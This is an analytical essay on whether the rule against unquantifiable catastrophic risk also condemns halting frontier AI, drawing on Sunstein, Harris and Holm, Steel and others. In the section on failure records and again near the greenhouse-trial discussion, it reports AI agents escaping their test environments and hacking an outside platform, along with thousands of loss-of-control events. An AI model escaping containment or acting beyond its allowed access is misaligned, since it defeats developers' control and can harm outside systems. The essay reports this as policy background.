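# The objection that halting AI development also carries unquantifiable catastrophic risks

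## The rule against unquantifiable risk and the proposals to halt AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of training more capable ones. A growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want an enforced halt to that training. Some of them argue that more capable systems will probably cause a disaster. Others argue that nobody can put a credible upper limit on the chance of a disaster, and that people should not take a risk without such a limit.

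The symmetry objection is a reply to the argument from the missing limit. Critics of a halt point out that stopping AI might also cause or permit catastrophes. For example, it might leave people without defences against an engineered pandemic or give the lead to a less careful state, and nobody can put a credible limit on those chances either. If a risk without a limit is enough to rule out developing frontier AI, it seems enough to rule out halting it as well. The strength of the objection depends on the exact wording of the rule and on which halt the rule's defenders have in mind.

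### Risk, uncertainty and the missing failure record

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line. He considered the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain, but not roulette, because a player can calculate the odds. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) places risk and uncertainty on a continuum. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death is a risk. If analysts can say only that a probability is between 1% and 10%, he calls this bounded uncertainty. If they can say only that it is between 1% and 99%, they are close to pure uncertainty. Ignorance is worse still, because people cannot even list the harms they face.

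Policy analysts also speak of deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Unquantifiable risk is a narrower concept. It means a possible harm for which nobody can give a credible probability, or even a credible upper limit on that probability.

Many economists doubt that there are risks that cannot be given a probability. They argue that a person can always name the odds at which she would bet, and that those odds are her probability. Sunstein answers with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, will give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

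There are many estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop five developers from building more advanced models. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, by the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), cites a survey in which most AI experts gave a probability of 10% or more to human extinction, or something equivalent, from advanced AI. Tokson favours regulation but concedes that the 10% is the experts' best guess rather than a calculation from historical or experimental data.

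Flight records, for example, can be used to put an upper limit on the chance of a crash. If a type of airliner has a chance *p* of a fatal crash on each flight, the chance that it completes *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After three million flights without a fatal crash, an analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance is below about one in a million per flight, provided that future flights resemble past ones. There is less data on severe reactor accidents, so engineers take the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, trace the sequences of failures that would damage the core, and combine the rates along each sequence. People dispute the results, but the inputs come from observation.

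Neither method carries over well to frontier AI. *n* is zero for superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. A clean safety record for earlier models is weak evidence about later ones, because each generation differs from the last in the capabilities that make it dangerous. There is also no agreed list of the component failures that would together cause a catastrophe.

There is now a record of smaller failures. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs describe how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. They also cite reports that several companies were later investigating thousands of loss-of-control events. These incidents make it hard to maintain that AI systems stay within the limits their developers set, but they don't establish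 an upper limit on how much worse a failure could be. Aviation investigators can learn about crashes from near misses because they understand how one turns into the other, and no one has that understanding for AI.

Tokson thinks estimators can do better than this suggests. He would split an extinction scenario into components: developers build a supercapable AI, it fails to share human goals, and a less capable species dies out as a result. Each component has precedents, such as existing AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, or native animals that invasive species have wiped out. Multiplying the component probabilities gives an estimate for the whole. Tokson is answering the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, who hold that extinction by AI is so unlike any earlier event that history is no guide, and who conclude that governments should not regulate on such a basis.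 Tokson is more convincing on whether an estimate is possible, but his method does not give a useful limit. If a cautious analyst can place each of the three components only between 10% and 90%, the product could be anywhere between 0.1% and 73%.

Insurers use failure records to set prices, but their reluctance to cover a catastrophic AI incident doesn't necessarily confirm that the risk is unquantifiable. The plaintiffs quote the filing for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite such an incident. The quoted passage gives the scale of the harm as the reason, and an insurer could know the probability of an event exactly and still lack the money to cover it.

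### The unquantifiability rule

The rule holds that an activity is intolerable if it might cause a catastrophe whose probability nobody can credibly bound. Every probability is at most 1, so the bound must be low enough to be useful, and anyone who applies the rule needs a tolerance level *t*. Activity *A* is then intolerable if it might cause catastrophe *C* and the evidence does not support the claim that the probability of *C*, given *A*, is at or below *t*. This test also excludes activities with a well-measured probability of catastrophe above *t*, but people can object to those without a special rule, so the rule adds something only when the probability has not been well measured.

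For the catastrophes at issue, *t* would have to be very small. The gravest are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world war that killed a tenth of the population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, so a developer cannot defend a training run by observing that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. It also contains no term for the benefits of the activity, and none for the dangers of the alternative. In this it differs from maximin, the strategy of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which Tokson recommends for AI. Someone who follows maximin has to look at the worst outcome of every option, including the option of stopping. Someone who follows the unquantifiability rule can examine a single activity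 and condemn it. The symmetry objection starts from that gap, much as Sunstein's older complaint against the precautionary principle does: he argues that a regulator who applies it consistently ends up paralysed, since precautions carry risks too. (The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proven the harm.)

The word "might" also needs some threshold, or an inventive critic could use the rule to forbid anything. Sunstein reports that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a version of the precautionary principle, counts only threats that are in some sense realistic.

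### Who comes closest to holding the rule

No prominent advocate of a halt states the rule in this form, but it can be reconstructed from proposals that come close to it. The most widely supported is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. The requirement for scientific consensus works much like the rule, since a lack of knowledge is enough to keep the prohibition in place. The requirement for public support works differently, because the public could accept a risk that no scientist can bound, or refuse a small one. The statement also covers only superintelligence, whereas a halt as defined above would stop training well short of it.

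Individual signatories go further, or argue differently, in remarks collected in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the U.S. National Security Council, says a technology that could match humanity's own powers "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks for systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Read literally, both men want these outcomes to be impossible, which is stricter than a low upper limit on their probability. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, denies that the proposal is a ban "in the usual sense" and calls it a requirement of adequate safety measures. His reason is that the developers themselves see a significant chance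 of extinction, which is an argument from high probability and doesn't require any view on unquantifiable risk.

The lawsuits contain the same mixture. The plaintiffs in California write that the companies have "no reliable method to control" their systems, which is close to the rule, but they also call the odds that company leaders have named "intolerably high". According to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a separate group of eight states wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. That condition has the structure of the rule, but it applies only to one company and one class of system.

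Nassim Taleb and colleagues state the rule in general terms, outside the AI debate, in a 2014 paper that Sunstein quotes. They hold that it "is not justifiable" to expose an entire system to something whose potential harm nobody understands merely because existing models predict no bad outcome. Sunstein cites the paper in connection with genetically modified food. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the weaker claim that unsettled science about AI's threat to human existence could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law. Such regulation can stop far short of a prohibition, so a lawyer could accept that claim and still reject the rule.

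### Kinds of halt

The proposals differ in scope, length and exit condition, meaning what would have to be true for the halt to end. A halt with an end date or an exit condition is a pause.

In the smallest version of a halt, a single company stops its own work. Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data) from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), small-scale internal research continues, and the company will wait longer if its safety and security work falls short by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and presents his own policy as slowing down instead.

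U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a nationwide halt in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, and it would ban superintelligence indefinitely. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above a threshold of training compute. The House bill sets that threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new agency would adjust it each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

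A draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence aims for a worldwide halt. The Statement on Superintelligence names no country, so it is most naturally read as calling for a worldwide halt too. In an earlier essay, summarised in DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*, Amodei ranked a full pause among governments as the hardest kind of agreement to reach.

The proposed halts range from Anthropic's six weeks to the permanent ban on superintelligence. The American pause has no set end date and would last until the government had staffed a new department and written its rules, which could well take years.

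Exit conditions vary even more, and they matter most for the unquantifiability rule. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 until it had further safeguards, and the company itself judges whether that condition is met. The pause in the American bill ends when an institution exists. The signatories of the Statement would wait for scientific knowledge. Only this last kind of condition addresses the worry about missing limits, because a department could be fully staffed while the probability of catastrophe remained as obscure as before. Sunstein notes that ignorance can turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into measurable risk, as information comes in. If AI researchers can gather that information only by studying more capable systems than they already have, a halt might never meet its exit condition.

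The dangers of a halt depend on its kind, so a critic who says that halting AI risks catastrophe has to specify which halt. If the United States alone stopped for several years, Chinese developers could carry on and overtake American ones. A six-week halt at one company would barely affect the contest between states. In a worldwide halt that every government obeyed, no rival could gain ground, but every country would forgo whatever protection more capable AI might have brought. Amodei's position also depends on the kind of halt. He opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", yet a bill before the U.S. Congress quotes him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thinks slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would do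 little strategic harm.

The effect of a halt's length depends on whether a risk is a state risk or a transition risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Large nuclear arsenals create one, because each year brings some chance of war. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is a constant *h*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ. With an illustrative *h* of 0.1%, that is roughly one in nine thousand over six weeks, about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. People incur a transition risk once, in passing to a new condition, and the standard example is the first creation of superintelligence. Waiting does not add to a transition risk, and reduces it only if people use the time to prepare.

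A pause therefore trades one kind of risk for the other. While it lasts, humanity still faces the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI, and the transition to advanced AI still lies ahead. A permanent ban, if it held, would avoid the transition but leave humanity exposed to the background hazard indefinitely.

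## The symmetry objection, premise by premise

The symmetry objection comes from an argument about health and environmental regulation that Sunstein published in 2003 in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. He objects to a strong version, which requires regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. Once a claim of danger passes a minimal test of scientific plausibility, the presumption favours strict controls. Sunstein argues that this principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each carries some risk.

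### Arsenic and the paralysis argument

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, but scientists disagreed about how dangerous low doses are. On the most pessimistic assumptions, the old limit caused 112 deaths a year, while on the most optimistic ones the new limit would save only about five lives. The pessimistic figure was plausible, so the strong principle seems to require the lower limit.

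But the lower limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and spending that much may itself cause deaths, since people with less money tend to be less healthy. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), a shorter version of the argument, cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs. At those rates, the lower limit would cause roughly 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also said that in parts of the country with a lot of natural arsenic, the cost of removing it had forced water companies to close, and their customers had dug private wells with even worse water.

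Sunstein endorses none of these figures and notes that economists dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe in the link, because the strong principle requires no better evidence. The principle therefore rules out the new limit as well as the old one. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because habits of mind such as loss aversion lead people to overlook some of the risks.

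A regulator who was free to compare the two sets of deaths could make some progress. The new limit would be worth having if it saved 112 lives and caused 13 deaths, but not if it saved five and caused 29. The regulator is paralysed only because the strong principle requires treating each plausible danger as decisive, without weighing one against another. Dropping the principle would not help as much with AI, because there are no comparable ranges of deaths for either halting development or continuing it.

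Sunstein's examples of harmful precautions resemble the dangers that critics attribute to a halt. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from badly tested ones, but it also withholds drugs that would have saved some patients. Critics say a halt would likewise withhold defences against pandemics. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and a halt in one country may lead less careful developers elsewhere to take over the work. Expensive regulation makes people poorer, and a world that gave up more capable AI might stagnate.

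The AI argument still has to establish more than the original did, because the unquantifiability rule applies only to catastrophes, while a few dozen deaths from lost income are enough to trigger the strong principle.

### The precautionary paradox

Harris and Holm (2002) make a similar argument in medical ethics in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*. They reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, who wanted scientists to pause before developing treatments that extend life. He feared that such treatments could leave people with shorter and more diseased lives, because of mutations that natural selection had not removed. He also warned against eliminating the gene variant that causes sickle cell disease in people with two copies, because one copy gives some protection against malaria. Harris and Holm answer that thousands of people will die of sickle cell disease during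 the pause. Caution about the treatment therefore causes a harm that we should also be cautious about permitting, which they call the paradox of precaution.

They then build a version of the precautionary principle meant to be as reasonable as possible. It covers only harms that are serious, irreversible and beyond remedy, and it requires effective measures to prevent them, even when they are unlikely. They argue that it still blocks nearly everything. For example, before farmers grow a genetically modified crop commercially, scientists should run large field trials to see whether its genes spread. But those trials might do harm, so the principle forbids them, and for the same reason it forbids small trials and laboratory work, so nobody gathers the evidence that would show whether the danger is real.

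This regress is a different objection from the paradox. In the sickle cell case, the principle requires people both to pause and not to pause. In the crop case, it clearly requires them to stop, and the objection is that this requirement is too conservative and can never be lifted. A defender of a permanent ban on superintelligence could accept the regress, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a pause that ends when scientists know enough.

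Harris and Holm also object to demands for proof that an activity is harmless, because such a proof would have to cover every future instance of it. This objection applies to campaigners who want developers to make harm from AI impossible, but not to a rule with a tolerance level, since a statistical limit such as one in a million does not require proof of harmlessness.

*A Paradox Out of Context* (Sandin 2006) defends the principle. According to his opponent's reply, Sandin thinks Harris and Holm read it too literally. In practice, the people who apply the principle specify which threats count, how much evidence they need and what precaution they will take, and with those details it no longer forbids everything.

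Holm, in *Reply to Sandin*, answers that some official versions do invite a literal reading. A 1992 treaty on the Baltic Sea calls for preventive measures whenever there is reason to assume that a substance may endanger health, harm marine life, damage amenities or interfere with other legitimate uses of the sea. He adds that the version he and Harris attacked already contained the details Sandin asks for. Those details do not prevent the regress, he says, because scientists had identified important and reasonably founded risks before anyone produced the first modified plant. He concludes that adding context cannot make an incoherent principle coherent.

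Holm is right that adding details does not automatically help, but limiting the principle to very large harms does stop the regress. A trial in a sealed greenhouse could do much less harm than planting a crop across a continent, so the principle can permit the trial and forbid the planting. The trial then supplies evidence about the next step. The principle could also allow researchers to study a more capable AI model if they can keep it from affecting anything outside the laboratory. Agents escaped OpenAI's test environments in July 2026, which is a reason to doubt that developers can currently rely on such containment.

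A threshold for the size of the harm also weakens the original paradox. Deaths from sickle cell disease count under the principle Harris and Holm constructed because they are serious, irreversible and beyond remedy, but the unquantifiability rule excludes them because they are not a catastrophe of unknown probability.

### The argument applied to AI

The symmetry objection can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

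1. An activity is intolerable if it might cause a catastrophe whose probability nobody can credibly bound.
2. A halt to frontier AI might lead to a catastrophe.
3. Nobody can credibly bound the probability of that catastrophe.
4. Therefore a halt to frontier AI is intolerable.

Premise 1 is the rule that some people use to argue against AI development. The critic does not have to believe it, because she is trying to show that it also rules out the halt they propose.

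Supporters of the rule could reply that they stated it badly. They could add a condition that the rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends, similar to the one the philosopher Daniel Steel places on precautionary principles. They could also restrict the rule to people who actively impose a risk. They might argue that a company that trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on everyone else, whereas a government that halts the training at most withholds a benefit.

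This second reply is appealing because premise 1 is about what an activity might *cause*, while premise 2 is about what a halt might *lead to*. If an engineered virus kills a billion people whom more capable AI would have protected, the people who released the virus caused the catastrophe and the halt permitted it. The objection works only if the rule covers both causing and permitting. Whether it should depends on whether the difference matters morally when the stakes are this high, and on which baseline we use. If the baseline is a world in which companies keep training larger models, the halt is the intervention, and its supporters are responsible for what follows from it.

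Some possible catastrophes are easier to blame on the halt itself. In the online discussion *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, one commenter suggests that heavy regulation of AI could make permanent totalitarianism more likely. To prevent every large training run in the world, a government would need extensive powers of inspection and enforcement, and it might never give them up. The commenter puts the existential risk from misaligned AI at around 5% and argues that the expected value of regulation could easily be negative. His argument supports premise 2 but is hard to reconcile with premise 3, because someone who calculates expected values thinks that he can estimate the probabilities.

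Premise 2 also applies to other technologies. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* defends some versions of the precautionary principle against the charge of paradox. But it also points out that not pursuing heritable changes to human genes may carry plausible and significant risks to future generations, who would inherit diseases that the technology might have removed. Supporters of a carefully worded principle therefore still have to consider what happens if they hold a technology back.

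Anyone who denies premise 2 has to answer the alleged catastrophes one at a time. Frontier AI might not do much to prevent pandemics, or narrow AI (systems built for one domain, such as protein structure) might prevent them just as well. A worldwide halt would give no rival the lead if every state obeyed it. Stagnation might be unpleasant without being catastrophic. A defender of the rule could also limit it to existential catastrophes and argue that humanity would recover from anything a halt caused, if only by resuming AI development later.

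Both sides have to use the same threshold for "might." Harris and Holm joke that a principle that applied to serious harm to a single person would have stopped the inventor of apple pie after the first pie, since people have choked on it. Counting every conceivable consequence of a halt would make premise 2 true, but only in the sense that apple pie might be dangerous. If supporters of a halt have to describe a realistic path from AI training to disaster, their critics have to describe an equally realistic path from a halt to disaster.

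Premise 3 concerns evidence. There are historical records of pandemics, wars and economic stagnation, but none of superintelligence. If those records give a credible limit on the dangers of a halt, the objection fails here, because the rule would then apply to development but not to the halt. The critic can reply that the records don't cover the dangers that matter most. For example, records of past epidemics are little help in predicting the harm from a virus designed to spread, and no help in estimating how many of its victims a future AI system could have saved.

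### When the rule condemns both options

If all three premises are true, people might conclude that the rule is incoherent, that it is incomplete, or that AI development should proceed.

Holm concludes that the precautionary principle in general is incoherent. Whether the unquantifiability rule is incoherent depends on what "intolerable" means. If it means "forbidden", and a government has to either allow frontier training or stop it, then the rule forbids both options and nobody can obey it. But "intolerable" could also mean that an option carries a danger nobody should have to face. A doctor can think this about every treatment available to a patient, and about leaving the patient untreated, without contradicting herself. She still has to choose, so she needs some other way to decide.

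A pause escapes the dilemma only if someone finds a credible limit before it ends. Otherwise, developers either resume training, which the rule condemns, or the pause becomes a permanent halt. The case for a pause under the rule is therefore strongest when researchers have a realistic chance of finding such a limit and the pause is short enough that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe itself.

The rule is incomplete if it identifies a real reason for concern but gives no way to choose between two options that both raise it. Sunstein comes close to this view. He allows that amending the precautionary principle could remove the paralysis, but says the principle would then look more and more like an ordinary weighing of benefits and costs. He finds it plausible to supplement the principle with maximin in some cases, but replies that maximin is a different principle and should be defended under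 its own name.

The rule might also have a more modest purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* separates interpretations that guide action from ones that set standards of evidence or procedures, such as reversing the burden of proof. A procedural version of the unquantifiability rule would require AI companies to produce evidence about the probability of catastrophe, and would leave the final decision to a fuller comparison. It could do this without causing paralysis, but it would still require a judgement about the alternatives. Holm raises this problem for the Rio Declaration, which recommends only cost-effective measures. He asks how anyone can know which measures are cost-effective if the science is so uncertain, and the same question applies to a halt.

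It does not follow that AI development should proceed. A rule that makes both options intolerable gives no reason to choose either. If the critic accepts premise 1, she has to admit that development is intolerable too. If she rejects it, she can no longer use it to show that a halt is intolerable, and she has only removed one argument against development. Other arguments for a halt remain, including that catastrophe is too likely. Sunstein himself says that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", so it supports deregulation no more than regulation.

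The failure of the rule supports proceeding only if the critic also adopts a default in favour of new technology. Some lobbyists and think tanks have proposed such a default, called the innovation principle. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes a mild version, under which regulators would take full account of how their rules affect innovation, and a much stronger one from the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. The strong version draws on the idea that people should be free to experiment with a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and that any problems can be dealt with later. Kaivanto calls it a mirror image of the strictest precautionary principle. Both let a lack of knowledge determine the outcome, because when nobody can establish how dangerous a technology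 is, the strict precautionary principle stops it and the strong innovation principle allows it.

Kaivanto proposes that regulators compare the expected loss from wrongly stopping a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If one is much larger, they should avoid that error. Otherwise, they should wait and monitor. If the evidence cannot distinguish dangerous technologies from safe ones at all, the model leaves no room for waiting, and regulators should avoid whichever error has the larger expected loss. On this model, a lack of evidence favours neither stopping nor allowing a technology. But expected losses depend on probabilities, which people lack if premise 3 and its counterpart for AI development are true.

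Even if nobody can bound the risk of catastrophe from developing AI or from halting it, that is no evidence that the two risks are equal. The chance of catastrophe might be 20% with development and 0.1% with a halt, or the other way round. Ignorance about the risks therefore doesn't support the argument that they cancel out and that people should decide only by what they can measure, such as the value of new medicines.

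### Harms that people can count

New medicines matter, but they belong in a different argument, because the number of lives lost by delaying them has an upper limit. If more capable AI would bring cures sooner, a halt would lead to more deaths. Nobody knows how many, but a cure cannot save more people than the disease would have killed, and health agencies count how many people die each year of cancer, heart disease and infections. Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year, and a five-year halt delays by five years a treatment that would prevent between a tenth and a half of those deaths. The delay would then lead to between 250,000 and 1.25 million additional deaths.

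That would be a terrible loss, but it has credible limits and would not threaten the survival of civilisation, so the unquantifiability rule does not cover it. Premises 2 and 3 require a catastrophe without a credible limit on its probability, so a critic cannot use this loss to support them.

Supporters of a halt cannot ignore such deaths either. Anyone who followed only the rule would accept any number of ordinary deaths to avoid a single risk without a limit, and few people would go that far. Supporters therefore have to weigh the lives lost because of a halt against the danger it would avert, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does when he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In the same kind of calculation, the deaths of the sickle cell patients in Harris and Holm are a reason to keep a pause in research short. The strength of that reason depends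 on how likely the treatment is to work and how much danger the pause would remove.

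## Rewording the rule to escape the objection

A supporter of a halt could try to reword the unquantifiability rule so that it condemns frontier AI but not the halt. The most detailed model for this comes from environmental policy, where Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* defends precaution against a dilemma. Critics argue that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty, and that strong versions run into Sunstein's paralysis argument.

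Steel thinks the usual answers to the dilemma fail. Some defenders add a minimum standard of evidence that a threat must meet before the principle applies, but this doesn't help if the harmful effects of the precaution meet the same standard. Sandin argues that context determines which risk is at issue, so when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, the risk of breeding resistant bacteria is not. Steel replies that resistance obviously matters to whether surgeons should do this. Other defenders say that the duty not to harm is weightier than the duty to help. But a government that enacts a regulation is acting, so Steel thinks any harm the regulation causes falls under the weightier duty too.

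### Steel's reconstruction

On Steel's account, anyone who applies the principle has to specify a harm condition (how bad the possible outcome is), a knowledge condition (how strong the evidence for it is) and a recommended precaution, all of which can vary from case to case. One version would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another would replace an activity with a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence that it will lead to such harm.

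Two constraints limit the choice of precaution. Consistency requires that the version of the rule used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel also requires, more generally, that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. People should therefore avoid versions of the rule under which any scientific doubt would prevent action, and they should not use cost comparisons as an excuse for endless delay.

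In his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Boyer-Kassem (2019) quotes one of Steel's favoured versions of the principle, which calls for phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. A version for AI might require people to halt any activity that could lead to human extinction by such a mechanism. For frontier AI, the mechanism would be that developers lose control of a superintelligence that does not share human goals.

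Writers on precaution often use "catastrophic" and "irreversible" without saying how many deaths make a catastrophe or how long damage must last to count as irreversible. Extinction is a much clearer harm condition. "Scientifically plausible" remains vague, though, and the results for each kind of halt depend heavily on how strictly people read it.

### Three halts and the consistency test

To test a halt for consistency, we treat it as the activity and ask whether it could lead to human extinction by a scientifically plausible mechanism.

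If the United States halts and China does not, Chinese developers might build superintelligence first and lose control of it. Anyone who uses the rule against American developers already accepts that losing control could lead to extinction. The halt therefore fails the test if it is also plausible that Chinese developers would carry on and that this would be more dangerous than if the Americans had continued, perhaps because the Americans would have been more careful. The halt might pass if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, since both countries would then slow down. But supporters of the halt would have to show that the dangerous path is implausible, which is harder than showing that it is unlikely.

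A verified worldwide halt removes this path if inspectors would catch any secret project. The main remaining danger is that humanity lacks a defence that more capable AI would have supplied. For a pandemic to make the halt fail, four things must be plausible together: a pathogen could kill everyone, it could appear during the halt, more capable AI would have stopped it, and nothing else would have. The first condition is demanding, because even a pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors and so would not count as extinction.

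Whether the principle can recommend a halt also depends on how governments enforce it. Steel says the principle cannot justify a preventive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, if no version of the principle can consistently recommend that war. If governments enforced a worldwide halt by threatening to bomb data centres in countries that refused to join, and a nuclear war could plausibly kill everyone, the principle could not consistently recommend the halt either. It also could not recommend a temporary halt that could plausibly make the later transition to superintelligence more dangerous, for instance because companies stockpile chips and then advance very quickly once the halt ends.

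A halt that exempts narrow AI has the best chance of passing. If narrow systems could design vaccines and detect outbreaks as well as frontier AI could, the halt would not leave people without a defence. However, the rule also covers narrow AI, so if a protein-design system could plausibly help someone make a pathogen capable of killing everyone, the rule requires people to halt work on it, and they lose that defence. The exemption therefore has to be limited to tools that help defenders without plausibly contributing to extinction. If such tools exist, and the worldwide halt is otherwise consistent, efficiency also favours the exemption, since it preserves some of AI's medical benefits at little extra risk.

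Consistency does not settle which version of the rule to use. A critic of the halt could define the harm condition as the death of at least a tenth of humanity and the knowledge condition as historical precedent. The Black Death probably killed more than a tenth of the people then alive, whereas superintelligence has no precedent. If a halt could leave people exposed to a comparable pandemic, this version consistently rules out the halt and permits development.

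Steel could object that demanding a precedent turns uncertainty about a new technology into a reason for inaction. According to Boyer-Kassem's review, he also defends precaution on historical grounds, finding many cases in which governments responded to environmental problems too late and at great cost, and few in which they rushed into seriously harmful regulation. Boyer-Kassem replies that this record supports precaution only in health and environmental policy, against catastrophes with a plausible mechanism, while Steel applies the principle to preventive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. A halt to AI also lies outside the record, because restricting a pesticide is a poor guide to what would be lost by forgoing a technology with uses in nearly every field.

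### When both worst outcomes are extinction

Stephen Gardiner instead limits when precaution applies. He recommends maximin, but only under four conditions, which Steel reports as follows:

1. Nothing is known about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is certain to avoid catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Every alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe.

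The first condition is doubtful, because even people who cannot give a credible number may have evidence that one danger is greater than another. The second fails if the halt itself could end in extinction, and even a permanent worldwide halt that nobody evaded would leave the background hazard in place. The third fails for any long halt that delays important medicines. The fourth holds if continued development might lead to extinction and there is no safe third option.

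If both options could end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer one over the other, since their worst outcomes are equally bad. If the worst outcome of a halt is a pandemic with survivors, maximin favours the halt. So the result depends on much the same factual dispute as the consistency test.

Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. Almost any decision rule recommends a precaution that sacrifices little and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so such cases are little help in deciding what to do when the conditions fail. Minimax regret, for example, is the rule of minimising the largest possible shortfall from the best available outcome. Give extinction a value of 0, survival without advanced AI 80 and survival with it 100. Suppose there are two possible futures, one in which only development causes extinction and one in which only the halt does. The largest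 possible regret is 80 for development and 100 for the halt, so minimax regret favours development, whereas maximin gives a tie. The numbers are invented, but minimax regret would favour development whenever survival with advanced AI is better than survival without it.

As an alternative to the strong precautionary principle, *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) proposes giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. A cautious person might, for instance, weight the benefit of surviving by the square of its probability. Suppose a halt has a 1% chance of extinction and development has a 10% chance, and survival is worth 100 with a halt and 115 with development. Ordinary expected value favours development, by 103.5 to 99, but squaring the survival probabilities favours the halt, by about 98 to 93. This approach can favour a halt even if the halt carries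 some risk of extinction, but it needs the probabilities that defenders of the unquantifiability rule say nobody has.

### Peterson's theorem

Even if a precautionary rule never condemns its own precaution, it may conflict with other principles of rational choice. The philosopher Martin Peterson published a theorem to this effect in 2006. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out its four assumptions:

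- **Precaution:** People should prefer the act that is less likely to lead to catastrophe, if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- **Trade-offs:** If a worse non-catastrophic outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.
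- **Dominance:** If one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, people should not prefer the other.
- **Ordering:** People can rank all the acts, and the ranking is transitive, so if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, *A* is better than *C*.

No decision rule can satisfy all four. The theorem requires only judgements that some outcomes are more likely than others, not numerical probabilities. Peterson rejects the precautionary assumption, though he accepts that a precautionary principle might still guide what people believe or how they choose their decision rules.

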